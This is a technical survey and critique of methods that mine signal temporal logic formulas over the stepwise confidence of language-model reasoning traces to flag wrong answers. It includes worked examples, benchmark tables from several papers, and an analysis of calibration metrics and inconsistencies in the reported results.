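The exact computation takes time exponential in the size of the formula. A faster version tests only selected settings, relying on the fact that lowering b or μ never makes this template harder to satisfy. If b = 2 and μ = 0.6 pass, every setting with b ≤ 2 and μ ≤ 0.6 also passes and needs no separate test. The method needs no labels, but it doesn't pick a best setting, so the engineer has to choose one.

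Jin, Donzé and colleagues (2013), in *Mining Requirements from Closed-Loop Control Models*, find formulas using a template and a simulator of the system. Their program chooses parameters for the template so that the formula holds in every run so far, then searches for a new run that violates it. If it finds one, it adds that run to its data and tries again. One could similarly sample new reasoning traces from a language model, but the procedure aims for a formula that every run satisfies, and such a formula can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

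Learning from good examples alone can produce trivial formulas, such as "confidence is always at least 0", which every trace satisfies. TeLEx, a tool by Susmit Jha and colleagues, avoids this by choosing parameters so that the examples only just satisfy the formula, as Bartocci and colleagues explain. It uses a smooth version of robustness so that gradient-based methods can find these parameters. A 2019 version also builds the formula's structure by fitting simple formulas, discarding poor ones and combining the rest into larger ones. TeLEx needs no examples of failure, but without them it can't detect whether wrong traces fit a formula equally well.

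Other methods use labelled examples of both kinds. Kong, Jones and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logic Inference for Classification and Prediction from Data*, learn a formula's structure and parameters together from trajectories labelled by whether they show a desired property, such as a car stopping successfully. Their formulas have the form "at some point, if this pattern occurs, that one follows". The program starts with the strictest candidates and moves to more permissive ones, looking for a small formula that predicts the labels well. The formula also has to predict the label from the beginning of a signal, which a monitor would need to stop bad traces early.

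A 2016 method described in the survey by Bartocci and colleagues builds a decision tree from labelled signals. It splits the signals using the simple formula that best separates the two classes, then does the same within each group. For example, a tree might accept every trace that satisfies "always at least 0.7" and test the others for "last two steps at least 0.8". Joining a tree's accepting paths with "or" turns it into a single STL formula.

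The 2016 method chooses each split without considering the later ones. *Learning Optimal Signal Temporal Logic Decision Trees for Classification* (2024) optimises the whole tree at once and achieves better classification rates than earlier methods.

Enumerative search tries formula templates from smallest to largest. It fits each template's parameters to minimise the share of misclassified signals and stops when this share is low enough, so it returns the smallest formula that meets the target. Because many templates are equivalent, the program compares their robustness values on sample signals and skips any template whose values match those of an earlier one.

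| Method | Data | What it optimises |
|---|---|---|
| Asarin and colleagues | One signal and a template | Nothing: it returns all parameters that work |
| Jin and colleagues | A simulation and a template | Parameters for which it finds no counterexample |
| TeLEx | Good examples only | Tightness of fit |
| Kong and colleagues | Labelled examples of both classes | Label prediction and small formula size |
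| Decision trees | Labelled examples of both classes | Separation of the classes at each split |
| Enumerative search | Labelled examples of both classes | Smallest formula with an acceptable error rate |

The more recent *Retrieval-Augmented Mining of Temporal Logic Specifications from Data* (2024) learns a formula's structure and parameters together, without restricting the search to a fragment of STL. In *Mining Specifications for Predictive Safety Monitoring*, Nesterini, Bartocci and colleagues (2025) learn short formulas that predict safety violations in autonomous driving, using simulated data in which one class may be far more common than the other. Reasoning traces have the same imbalance on easy tests. If a model is right 97% of the time, a formula that accepts every trace misclassifies only 3%, so a search that minimises misclassification may return a useless formula.

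### Six traces and one threshold

The objective affects the result even if there is only one number to learn. Consider the template "confidence is always at least μ" and these six traces:

| Trace | Stepwise confidence | Lowest | Answer | Probability of being right, for μ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.93, 0.90, 0.85, 0.95 | 0.85 | Right | 0.82 |
| B | 0.88, 0.80, 0.90, 0.92 | 0.80 | Right | 0.73 |
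| C | 0.90, 0.65, 0.84, 0.91 | 0.65 | Right | 0.38 |
| D | 0.91, 0.86, 0.75, 0.83 | 0.75 | Wrong | 0.62 |
| E | 0.84, 0.60, 0.72, 0.80 | 0.60 | Wrong | 0.27 |
| F | 0.86, 0.78, 0.55, 0.64 | 0.55 | Wrong | 0.18 |

The tightest threshold that accepts all the right answers is 0.65, the lowest value in trace C. A search for the fewest misclassified traces could return either 0.65, which misclassifies only D, or 0.8, which misclassifies only C.

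In *Confidence over Time*, Mao and colleagues instead minimise the negative log-likelihood, which measures how poorly the predicted probabilities fit the outcomes. Each probability p comes from the robustness ρ through the conversion in the previous section:

p = σ(αρ + β), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The loss for N traces, with y = 1 for a right answer and y = 0 for a wrong one, is:

L = −(1/N) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

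The scale α controls how quickly the probability changes with robustness. The offset β controls where the probability crosses 0.5, which happens at ρ = −β/α. The last column of the table uses α = 10 and β = 0. With these values, the loss is 0.591 at μ = 0.6, 0.496 at μ = 0.7 and 0.591 at μ = 0.8. Assigning every trace a probability of 0.5 would give a loss of 0.693.

The best threshold by this measure is 0.7, although it misclassifies both C and D. The log-likelihood penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so two mild errors score better than one larger error. If the program can also adjust α, it sets α to about 14.65, and the loss falls slightly to 0.479.

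If β can vary too, the threshold μ is ambiguous. For this template, the quantity inside σ is α × (lowest confidence − μ) + β, so "always at least 0.7" with offset β gives the same probabilities as "always at least 0.6" with offset β − 0.1α. The correct threshold therefore can't be determined from any amount of data.

A small sample can also make the scale too large. Without C and D, a threshold of 0.7 separates the remaining traces perfectly, and the loss keeps falling as α grows. The fitted probabilities would approach 0 and 1 based on just four traces. Mao and colleagues clip both the robustness values and the probabilities to avoid such extremes.

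### From 14 templates to a set of formulas

*Confidence over Time* adapts TeLEx to mine formulas from data with both right and wrong answers. It starts with 14 templates. Those for right answers include "WeakestLink", the "always at least μ" formula; "StartHigh" and "EndHigh", which apply the same condition to the first or last few steps; and "NeverSharpDrop", which limits the fall from one step to the next. Templates for wrong answers include "EndLow", "SharpDrop" and "FinalDecline". The procedure fits each template's parameters by minimising the log-likelihood loss.

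The program then builds larger formulas using a technique called signal lifting. It computes a fitted formula's robustness at every step and adds the resulting signal to the original data. Any template can then use this signal as an input, so the program can nest formulas without handling their full structure.

For example, let the inner formula be "confidence is at least 0.85 now or later". On the example trace, its robustness at the five steps is:

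r = (0.07, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05)

The program can now look for a step where confidence is at most 0.7 and r is at least 0. The third step qualifies, with margins of 0.09 and 0.05, so the combined score is +0.05. The nested formula "low, then high" received the same score in the previous section.

Finally, the program joins formulas with "and" or "or". The 14 templates form 91 pairs, which gives 91 formulas with "and" and 91 with "or". Nesting and different time windows bring the total to hundreds or thousands of candidates.

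The program searches separately for patterns of right and wrong reasoning. In the second search, it swaps the labels, so that high robustness should mean a wrong answer. But swapping the labels has the same effect as negating the formula, because σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x). The second search can therefore find something new only if its candidates include formulas whose negations weren't candidates in the first.

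The paper's most frequent and consistent patterns are simple. All four positive patterns are templates from the original library with fitted parameters. Of the four negative ones, three use a single "eventually", and the fourth, "Recovery", joins two with "and". None of the eight nests one temporal operator inside another, although nesting is the main thing signal lifting makes possible. The results therefore provide little evidence that confidence trajectories need the more expressive parts of STL.

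To score a new trace, the method converts each formula's robustness to a probability. If a formula describes a wrong-reasoning pattern, the method subtracts its probability from 1, so that a high number always indicates a right answer. It then takes a weighted combination of all the resulting probabilities.

### What happens when a program tries hundreds of formulas

With enough candidate formulas, some will separate right from wrong traces by luck. A formula unrelated to correctness has an AUROC of 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.058 on a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong traces. If a program tries 1,000 independent formulas of this kind, the best one should reach about 0.69 on that sample, or about 0.56 with 500 traces of each type. The candidates in *Confidence over Time* overlap heavily, so they act like a smaller set of independent formulas, which reduces this bias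 but doesn't remove it.

The standard remedy is to test the chosen formula on new traces. Mao and colleagues compute their metrics on held-out test sets and average them over five different divisions of the data (folds). This protects the final figures as long as the search never uses the test traces. It doesn't guarantee that the chosen formula is the right explanation, because several candidates may perform almost equally well and a different sample might favour another.

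Mining methods often limit complexity too. The decision-tree method can prune a large tree by weighing its error rate against its width, and choose among the pruned versions using validation data. Enumerative search favours small formulas by design. Mao and colleagues compared sets of 2, 10 and 16 templates and recommend 10, but the AUROC only varied from 0.610 to 0.617, with standard deviations of 0.006 to 0.008. Two templates did nearly as well as ten, so there is little reason to prefer a larger set if the monitor should be easy to understand.

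Picking the best result from several hand-written formulas can also overstate how well they work. *Temporalizing Confidence* tests three formulas with five reshaping options, one of which is no reshaping, on three sources of confidence. The paper highlights the lowest calibration error among these 45 combinations, and some of the winning combination's advantage may be luck.

Mao and colleagues expanded 432 examination questions to 1,296 by rewriting each one twice. All three versions of a question have to stay on the same side of the split between validation and test data. Otherwise, a threshold could be tuned on one version and tested on another, which would give it an unfair advantage.

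### A network that sets the parameters

When Mao and colleagues kept a formula's structure fixed and fitted its parameters to individual questions, the confidence thresholds varied considerably, while the time windows were more stable. Similarity between questions didn't explain this variation. They concluded that one set of thresholds would not suit every question, and added a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs another model's parameters.

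The hypernetwork takes a numerical representation of the question from a fixed text encoder and a summary of the trace's confidence trajectory, such as its mean, variance and slope. It uses these to set the thresholds, time windows, scale and offset for each formula. It trains on the same log-likelihood loss as the mining stage, but the structure of the formulas no longer changes.

The variation between questions is weaker evidence for this design than a comparison of the complete monitors. If the program has only one trace for a question, lowering the threshold of "always at least μ" always improves the likelihood when the answer is right, and raising it always does when the answer is wrong. No threshold is best in either case, so the fitted values may depend partly on where the optimisation starts and stops. In the comparison of complete monitors, the network improved the AUROC over fixed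 parameters in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, though by at most 0.028.

This improvement may not come from the formulas. Because the network controls the offset β, it could make α tiny and base each answer's probability only on the question and the average confidence. The formulas would then have almost no effect, though the monitor would still appear to use them. Training the same network without any formulas would test this, but none of the paper's ablations (versions with one part removed or changed) does so.

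### Can people still read the formulas?

A formula with fixed parameters is easy to explain. "The monitor flagged this answer because confidence fell below 0.7 at the third step" is a complete explanation that anyone can check. Mao and colleagues argue that their method remains interpretable because the network changes the formula's parameters but not its structure.

This preserves part of the explanation. Suppose the network chooses a threshold of 0.55 for one question and 0.75 for another, and both traces have a lowest confidence of 0.61. With α = 10 and β = 0, the first answer gets a probability of 0.65 and the second gets 0.20. A user can see that the second trace fell below its threshold, but not why the network chose a higher threshold for it. The threshold may also have little meaning by itself, since a different threshold and offset could produce the same probability.

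The network also weakens the guarantee that robustness provides. With fixed thresholds, a shift of less than 0.05 in every confidence value can't reverse a verdict that has an exact margin of 0.05. But the network sets the thresholds from the same trajectory, so a small shift in confidence may move them too. Without a limit on how much the thresholds can move in response, the margin no longer shows how large a shift the verdict can withstand.

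In *Thesis Proposal*, Mao (2026) plans to use a simpler final stage when monitoring agents, which are language models that use tools such as web search. A small classifier, such as logistic regression, would take the robustness scores as input and give each formula a fixed weight. Mao also plans to limit formulas to three levels of nesting and to test their readability. A language model would describe each formula in plain words, and three researchers would rate how easy the descriptions are to interpret.

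Even short formulas can be misleading. One of the proposal's examples joins "this is a retrieval step" and "confidence is at least 0.6" with "and", and requires both to hold throughout the first six steps. An agent that does anything other than retrieval in those steps violates the formula, however confident it is. The intended rule is probably that the agent should be confident whenever it retrieves information, which would be written as "if this is a retrieval step, then confidence is at least 0.6".

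## How well do temporal-logic monitors tell right answers from wrong ones?

Temporal-logic monitors are usually only slightly better than the model's mean token probability at ranking right answers above wrong ones, though on one benchmark the gain is larger for two of three models. The monitors' calibration error is often far lower, but a score can have low calibration error without separating right answers from wrong ones at all.

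The evidence comes from two direct tests by Mao and colleagues. *Temporalizing Confidence* reports the expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score. *Confidence over Time* adds the AUROC, which measures how well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

### The first test: Gaokao mathematics

In *Temporalizing Confidence*, Mao and colleagues tested Qwen-7B, an open model, on their set of 1,296 original and rewritten Gaokao questions. The originals come from the 2010 to 2022 exams. OpenAI's o1 model rewrote questions by changing the wording or the symbols while keeping the correct option. The results are averages over three runs, which differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random.

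The stepwise confidence came from three sources: token probabilities, the model's rating of its own confidence, and a measure the paper calls "internal". For each source, the paper compares the three hand-written formulas with the mean confidence over all steps and with two standard recalibration methods. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. Histogram binning replaces each confidence value with the share of right answers among earlier answers with similar values. Both methods need some answers already known to be right or wrong.

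| Source | Measure | Mean over steps | Best without STL | Best with STL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | ECE | 0.141 | 0.107 | 0.114 |
| Token probabilities | Brier | 0.225 | 0.218 | 0.218 |
| Self-rating | ECE | 0.542 | 0.095 | 0.076 |
| Self-rating | Brier | 0.498 | 0.255 | 0.234 |
| Internal | ECE | 0.603 | 0.173 | 0.056 |
| Internal | Brier | 0.564 | 0.259 | 0.238 |

STL gave no improvement on token probabilities. Taking the mean after causal minimum smoothing, with no formula, gave the lowest ECE. Of the 15 combinations of formula and smoothing option, 13 had a higher ECE than the plain mean.

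STL did much better on self-rated confidence, where the plain mean had an ECE of 0.542 and the best formula had 0.076. But histogram binning reached 0.095, with a standard deviation of 0.069 over the three runs, so the two methods are hard to tell apart. The "best with STL" column also has an advantage because it takes the lowest of 15 results, while the column without STL takes the lowest of eight.

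The Brier scores are less impressive. With STL they all lie between 0.218 and 0.257, and a monitor that gave every answer a confidence of 0.5 would score 0.25, whichever answers were right. The combination with the lowest ECE, 0.056, scores slightly worse than that, at 0.253. The paper's text also gives 0.056 as this combination's Brier score, probably by mistake, since that value doesn't appear in the paper's Brier table.

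A constant closer to the model's accuracy would do better still. The paper doesn't report Qwen-7B's accuracy, but one can estimate it from the tables. If a model has nearly the same confidence c in every answer and a share a of its answers is right, then:

Brier = (c − a)² + a(1 − a)

The first term is the square of the ECE. For the mean over steps with the internal measure, a(1 − a) is therefore about 0.564 − 0.603² = 0.200, which gives an accuracy of 28%. The same calculation gives 29% for both self-rating and token probabilities. Guessing among four options would give 25%. If these estimates are right, a monitor that always returns 0.28 would have a Brier score of about 0.20, lower than any STL result in the paper.

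### How calibration error can fall without discrimination

The formula "eventually confident" scores a trace by subtracting the threshold τ from its highest stepwise confidence and setting negative results to zero. Mao and colleagues tune τ on answers with known outcomes, so the formula can lower overconfident values by whatever amount fits the data.

Suppose a model gets 28 of 100 questions right. Its highest stepwise confidence is 0.94 on half of the questions and 0.98 on the other half, and each half contains 14 right answers. These confidence values then carry no information about which answers are right. The table shows what happens when τ is 0.68.

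| Score | Values | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest confidence | 0.94 or 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.5 |
| Highest confidence minus 0.68 | 0.26 or 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.5 |

The ECE falls by 97%, but the monitor still can't identify any wrong answers. The other two formulas allow the same adjustment. "Always stable" scores a trace by ε minus its largest drop. If the largest drop is usually about 0.1, setting ε to 0.38 puts most scores near 0.28. δ has the same role in "locally smooth".

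The Gaokao results fit this explanation. STL helped most on the self-rated and internal measures, where the mean was far too high. The mean was closer to the accuracy on token probabilities, so there was less to correct, and STL brought no gain. The formulas may also have separated some right answers from wrong ones, but ECE doesn't measure this, and the paper reports no AUROC.

### The second test: three models and four benchmarks

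In *Confidence over Time*, Mao and colleagues tested the mined formulas on the open models Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3-8B. The benchmarks were SciQ (science questions), CLadder (questions about cause and effect), Gaokao mathematics and Big-Bench Hard (BBH, varied reasoning tasks). Every question had a fixed set of possible answers, which made marking simple.

At a workshop where their lab, Safe Autonomous Systems, presented this work, participants debated how the probability of a model's choices relates to the probability of its mistakes (*Ivan presents LLM confidence calibration at Shonan*). The AUROC measures that relationship. In the table, "fixed" means that the formulas have the same parameters for every question, and "full" means that the hypernetwork sets them for each question. The last column compares the full monitor with the mean token probability.

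| Model | Benchmark | ECE, mean | ECE, full | AUROC, mean | AUROC, fixed | AUROC, full | AUROC gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | SciQ | 0.055 | 0.005 | 0.505 | 0.501 | 0.521 | +0.016 |
| Qwen3 | CLadder | 0.200 | 0.035 | 0.718 | 0.719 | 0.735 | +0.017 |
| Qwen3 | Gaokao | 0.150 | 0.109 | 0.800 | 0.749 | 0.777 | −0.023 |
| Qwen3 | BBH | 0.339 | 0.052 | 0.536 | 0.643 | 0.650 | +0.114 |
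| Gemma | SciQ | 0.396 | 0.048 | 0.551 | 0.580 | 0.581 | +0.030 |
| Gemma | CLadder | 0.127 | 0.018 | 0.644 | 0.646 | 0.667 | +0.023 |
| Gemma | Gaokao | 0.153 | 0.131 | 0.821 | 0.832 | 0.836 | +0.015 |
| Gemma | BBH | 0.209 | 0.039 | 0.548 | 0.657 | 0.661 | +0.113 |
| Llama | SciQ | 0.546 | 0.054 | 0.529 | 0.554 | 0.557 | +0.028 |
| Llama | CLadder | 0.402 | 0.009 | 0.507 | 0.513 | 0.519 | +0.012 |
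| Llama | Gaokao | 0.550 | 0.103 | 0.511 | 0.555 | 0.569 | +0.058 |
| Llama | BBH | 0.510 | 0.012 | 0.567 | 0.581 | 0.586 | +0.019 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) falls in all twelve rows, often by more than 80%. The AUROC rises in eleven, but in nine of those the gain is between 0.012 and 0.058. For Qwen3 on CLadder, the gain is 0.017, which means that out of 1,000 random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the monitor ranks 735 correctly, compared with 718 for the mean token probability. On Gaokao mathematics, Qwen3's mean token probability separates right answers from wrong ones better than the monitor does.

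If the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, a monitor set to catch half of the wrong answers would also flag 19% of the right ones at an AUROC of 0.735 and 21% at 0.718. With Llama on CLadder, where the full monitor has an AUROC of 0.519, it would flag 47% of the right answers, which is only slightly better than flagging answers at random.

The results for Qwen3 on SciQ show that a low ECE can mean little on an easy test. The monitor has an ECE of 0.005 and a Brier score of 0.025. For a model that is right 97.5% of the time, a constant confidence of 0.975 would give a Brier score within 0.001 of that. The monitor's AUROC is 0.521, with a standard deviation of 0.150 over the five folds. A spread that large is to be expected if each fold contains only a few wrong answers.

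The paper also compares the monitor with other ways of estimating confidence. In self-evaluation, the model rates its own answer. Self-consistency measures how often several sampled answers agree, and InternalInspector estimates confidence from the model's internal states. Among all these methods and the paper's own variants, the full monitor has the lowest or tied-lowest ECE in seven of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark. It has the highest AUROC in only three: Qwen3 on CLadder and BBH, and Gemma on CLadder.

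### Where the gains come from

The fixed formulas give the cleanest test of temporal logic, because the hypernetwork also takes the question as input. On CLadder, they improve on the mean's AUROC by only 0.001, 0.002 and 0.006 for the three models. For Qwen3 and Gemma, almost all of the small gain on this benchmark appears only when the hypernetwork is added, so that part may not come from the formulas.

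On BBH, by contrast, the fixed formulas alone contribute 0.107 to Qwen3's gain and 0.109 to Gemma's, so the question text can't be the main source. This is the paper's best evidence that the mined formulas capture something the mean misses. Llama gains only 0.014 from the fixed formulas there.

Even the BBH gains may not show that the monitor can tell good reasoning from bad within a task. BBH mixes different tasks, and a trajectory may reveal which task it comes from. Suppose a benchmark has two equally large tasks, and a model gets 90% of the questions right on one and 50% on the other. A score that depends only on the task would have an AUROC of 0.74, even though it can't separate right answers from wrong ones within either task. Ruling this out would require the AUROC within each task, but the paper gives a single figure for BBH as a whole. Neither paper compares its monitor with the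 length of the trace alone.

In the comparison described earlier, 2 templates did nearly as well as 10 or 16. Adding formulas should have helped more if complex temporal patterns were important.

### Did the baselines get the same help?

The comparison of calibration errors in *Confidence over Time* is uneven. The monitor's program fits its thresholds, scale and offset to labelled answers, then is tested on held-out answers from the same benchmark. Mao and colleagues implement the baselines "following their original descriptions", so they use the mean token probability without adjusting it to the labelled answers. A mean of 0.9 over a model's own tokens is not an estimate that 90% of its answers are right, so the two would match only by coincidence.

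A fairer baseline would convert the mean m into a probability in the same way as the monitor converts robustness:

p = σ(αm + β)

This is Platt scaling, a standard method that fits only two parameters. When α is positive, it leaves the AUROC of the mean unchanged but can remove much of its calibration error. If the monitor still had a lower ECE than the rescaled mean, that difference would be more informative than the one in the paper.

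For Llama on CLadder, the mean has an ECE of 0.402 and a Brier score of 0.413, which by the earlier formula fits an accuracy of about 50%. A program that learned this accuracy from the training answers and returned 0.5 every time would have an ECE close to zero on similar test answers. The full monitor's ECE is 0.009, but the AUROC rises only from 0.507 to 0.519, so the paper's figures give no reason to think that temporal logic was needed to reach that ECE.

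The first test included recalibrated baselines, but it appears to apply temperature scaling and histogram binning only to the confidence in a one-step answer, leaving the average confidence across reasoning steps uncalibrated. The results therefore don't show whether a formula with a tuned threshold beats a step average with the same tuning.

The AUROC avoids most of this problem, because a simple rescaling can't improve it. The comparison still favours the monitor somewhat, since the monitor is trained to combine several features and taking the mean involves no training. A small classifier using the mean, the lowest value and the slope of each trajectory would be a fairer baseline. In his thesis proposal, Mao plans to report AUROC as well as ECE for tool-using agents, and to compare early warnings from STL with those from a plain confidence threshold. He also plans to compare the formulas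 with other groups' methods for agents.

### Results that can't all be right

Some of the published values are mathematically impossible. For any set of answers, the Brier score is at least the square of the ECE. To see why, let e = c − y be the error of each confidence value, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The proof has three steps:

1. Within a group of answers, the gap between mean confidence and accuracy is the absolute value of the mean of e. Positive and negative errors can cancel in that mean, so the gap is at most the mean of |e|.
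2. Averaging over the groups, weighted by size, shows that the ECE is at most the mean of |e| over all answers.
3. The square of a mean is never larger than the mean of the squares. So ECE² is at most the mean of e², which is the Brier score.

The rule holds for any choice of groups. It also holds for averages over folds or runs, again because the square of a mean is at most the mean of the squares. Four results for the InternalInspector baseline in *Confidence over Time* break the rule, as does one result for "eventually confident" with exponential decay smoothing in *Temporalizing Confidence*.

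| Model and benchmark | Reported ECE | Lowest possible Brier | Reported Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, SciQ | 0.831 | 0.691 | 0.055 |
| Gemma, BBH | 0.995 | 0.990 | 0.001 |
| Llama, SciQ | 0.641 | 0.411 | 0.132 |
| Llama, BBH | 0.887 | 0.787 | 0.039 |
| Qwen-7B, Gaokao (internal) | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.241 |

For Gemma on BBH, the Brier score is nearly perfect and the ECE is nearly the worst possible. This could happen if one measure used the probability of a right answer and the other used the probability of a wrong answer. Whatever the cause, these rows can't show that the STL monitor is better calibrated than InternalInspector. The fifth violation is larger than it looks because the ECE had a standard deviation of 0.497 over three runs, which raises the lowest possible Brier score to at least about 0.41.

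Other results are possible in principle but hard to reconcile. For Llama on CLadder, the fixed formulas have an ECE of 0.010 and a Brier score of 0.285. If every confidence value in a group equals the group's accuracy c, the group's Brier score is c(1 − c), which is at most 0.25. A score with an ECE near zero should therefore have a Brier score of about 0.25 or less, unless confidence varies a lot within the groups.

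A similar problem affects the lowest ECE in the first paper. If Qwen-7B's accuracy was about 28%, an ECE of 0.056 should come with a Brier score near 0.20, but the table has 0.253. To reach 0.253, about 6% of the answers would need almost completely wrong confidence values, with the rest perfectly calibrated. More likely, the two tables use different thresholds or different sets of answers.

The SciQ results in the second paper also seem to describe different sets of answers. Llama's mean token probability has an ECE of 0.546. Confidence can't exceed 1, so if this error comes from overconfidence, at most 45% of the answers are right, and the earlier formula gives an estimate of 31%. Yet self-evaluation for the same model and benchmark has an ECE of 0.056, a Brier score of 0.066 and an AUROC of 0.573. With an AUROC that weak, a Brier score that low requires an accuracy of about 93%. For Gemma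 on SciQ, the same calculations give an accuracy of about half from the mean token probability and 94% from self-evaluation.

The paper describes identical data splits and inference settings for all methods, but self-evaluation may have used a different prompt, or the marking program may have failed to read the final answer from many long traces. If the marking failed, the monitor partly learned to predict marking failures. The full monitor's SciQ results fit the lower accuracies, so it can probably be compared fairly with the mean but not with self-evaluation.

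These errors make it more important to replicate the STL monitor's AUROC figures independently, especially where a gain is only one or two hundredths, though they don't show that the figures are wrong.

### A running average from the same group

Mao and Venkat (2026), in *Recurrent Confidence Chain*, take account of earlier steps without using temporal logic. Their method first computes a confidence q for each step, ignoring tokens with little connection to the previous step. It then updates a running average p:

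p(i) = δq(i) + (1 − δ)p(i − 1)

The last value of p is the confidence in the answer. A weak step lowers the average and then gradually loses influence. For the five-step trace used earlier, with δ = 0.4 and without the token filter, the result is 0.85, compared with a plain mean of 0.83. The method needs no training, but someone has to choose δ. The paper's best results typically come from values between 0.2 and 0.6.

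Mao and Venkat used two of the same models and two of the same benchmarks as the STL paper. Both papers also include SAR, a baseline that gives more weight to the tokens that matter most to the meaning. The table compares the calibration errors from the two papers.

| ECE | Qwen3, Gaokao | Qwen3, CLadder | Gemma, Gaokao | Gemma, CLadder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running average | 0.036 | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.110 |
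| Full STL monitor | 0.109 | 0.035 | 0.131 | 0.018 |
| Mean, running-average paper | 0.140 | 0.126 | 0.143 | 0.113 |
| Mean, STL paper | 0.150 | 0.200 | 0.153 | 0.127 |
| SAR, running-average paper | 0.139 | 0.082 | 0.095 | 0.133 |
| SAR, STL paper | 0.373 | 0.406 | 0.381 | 0.388 |

The running average has a lower ECE than the STL monitor on mathematics but a higher one on CLadder. Mao and Venkat report no AUROC, so it is unclear which method better separates right answers from wrong ones. Comparing the two papers directly is also risky because their results for the same baseline differ. For Qwen3 on CLadder, SAR has an ECE of 0.082 in one paper and 0.406 in the other, a gap about twenty times the difference between the running average and the STL monitor on the same questions.

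## Do simpler rules about the shape of uncertainty survive independent testing?

All the tests of temporal-logic monitors so far come from Mao and colleagues, but a simpler rule, which needs no mining or training, has been tested independently. It requires that a model never become less certain of its final answer as it reasons. Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, proposed the rule in March, and Cochran (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, reproduced the main result in September. Traces that follow the rule end in right answers more often, but the rule is a weak filter, and uncertainty at the last step alone usually ranks traces better.

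### Five samples after every step

Zhao's rule uses uncertainty in the model's answers, whereas Mao and colleagues use next-token probabilities. After each step of a trace, the program samples five continuations from the model, each at most 150 tokens long. It extracts the final number from each and computes the entropy of the five answers, using natural logarithms and treating each answer's share as its probability. The entropy is 0 if all five agree, 0.50 if only four agree, and 1.61 if all five differ.

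A trace passes if its entropy never rises by more than 0.01 from one step to the next. Zhao doesn't use temporal logic, but this is an STL formula:

□(ΔH ≤ 0.01)

For example, the entropies (1.05, 0.67, 0.50, 0) pass. The entropies (0.67, 0, 0.50, 0) fail because entropy rises from 0 to 0.50 at the third step, where one of the five continuations gave a different answer. Zhao says entropy decreases at every step in a passing trace, but the formula also accepts entropy that stays the same, so a trace with five different answers after every step would pass.

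The exact tolerance hardly matters, mostly because the sampling is coarse. Zhao got identical results for every tolerance from 0 to 0.10 and took this as a sign of robustness, but the entropy of five answers has only seven possible values, and the closest two are about 0.10 apart. Some continuations give no usable answer, which adds a few more values, but Cochran found that only 1.9% of all rises were 0.10 or smaller.

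Coarse sampling also makes the rule sensitive to chance. Suppose that after each of five steps, a model would give the same answer 95% of the time. Its uncertainty never changes, but each set of five continuations has a 23% chance of including a different answer. The rule would flag this trace about 61% of the time.

### The pilot as an error flag

Zhao first tested the rule with the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 300 problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics word problems. The 221 traces that passed were right 68.8% of the time, and the 79 that failed were right 46.8% of the time. If a monitor flags every trace that fails, these percentages give the following counts:

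| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 152 | 69 | 221 |
| Flagged | 37 | 42 | 79 |
| Total | 189 | 111 | 300 |

The monitor catches 42 of the 111 errors (38%) and flags 37 of the 189 right answers (20%). A flagged answer is wrong 53% of the time, compared with 37% for all answers. In its discussion of failures, the paper swaps the two flagged counts and describes 42 flagged traces as right. The correct number must be 37, because 42 right answers out of 79 would give an accuracy of 53.2%, not 46.8%.

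The pilot probably overstates the effect. When Zhao repeated it with three other random seeds, the gaps in accuracy between passing and failing traces were 8.3, 13.8 and 5.2 percentage points, compared with 21.9 in the pilot. On all 1,319 GSM8K test problems, the gap was 11.5 points (93.2% against 81.7%).

The model's accuracy also rose from 63% in the pilot to about 90% in the full run. The pilot problems were a random sample from the same test set, and chance can't explain a gap this large. Something in the set-up or the marking must have changed, but the paper doesn't identify what.

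Zhao also tested the rule on MATH-500, a set of 500 harder problems. There the gap was 33.3 points (63.7% against 30.4%).

### An independent reproduction

Cochran preregistered the study, publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before running the main experiments, which prevents a researcher from choosing whichever analysis gives the best result. The study used both complete benchmarks and four open models, and 7,013 of the 7,276 planned records were usable. Zhao's code isn't available, so Cochran rebuilt the method from the paper, with seven known differences. For example, the main traces were more random, and a different rule divided them into steps.

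The fourth model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, is a reasoning model trained to imitate the long traces of a larger model. In the table, "gap" is the accuracy of passing traces minus that of failing ones. The last three columns show how well the yes/no rule, the number of rises in entropy, and the entropy at the last step each rank right answers above wrong ones.

| Model | Benchmark | Passing | Gap, points | AUROC, rule | AUROC, rises | AUROC, last step |
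|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | GSM8K | 56% | +9.6 | 0.591 | 0.620 | 0.606 |
| Qwen2.5 | MATH-500 | 15% | +27.5 | 0.569 | 0.690 | 0.771 |
| Mistral | GSM8K | 69% | +20.7 | 0.589 | 0.596 | 0.612 |
| Mistral | MATH-500 | 30% | +7.5 | 0.601 | 0.641 | 0.701 |
| Llama 3.1 | GSM8K | 51% | +21.9 | 0.667 | 0.700 | 0.728 |
| Llama 3.1 | MATH-500 | 16% | +21.9 | 0.568 | 0.675 | 0.774 |
| R1-Distill | GSM8K | 1.3% | +48.9 | 0.514 | 0.562 | 0.812 |
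| R1-Distill | MATH-500 | 0.6% | +10.0 | 0.502 | 0.599 | 0.786 |

The gap is positive in all eight combinations of model and benchmark, and its 95% confidence interval excludes zero in seven. In the eighth, only three traces passed, so the estimate is almost useless. On Qwen2.5, the model from the original study, the gaps are close to those in Zhao's full runs.

A rule can show a large gap in accuracy and still be a poor monitor. The table below shows how the rule performs as an error flag for Qwen2.5, with counts calculated from the published accuracies.

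| Run | Flagged | Errors caught | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, GSM8K | 421 of 1,319 | 77 of 138 (56%) | 344 of 1,181 (29%) |
| Reproduction, GSM8K | 566 of 1,296 | 118 of 200 (59%) | 448 of 1,096 (41%) |
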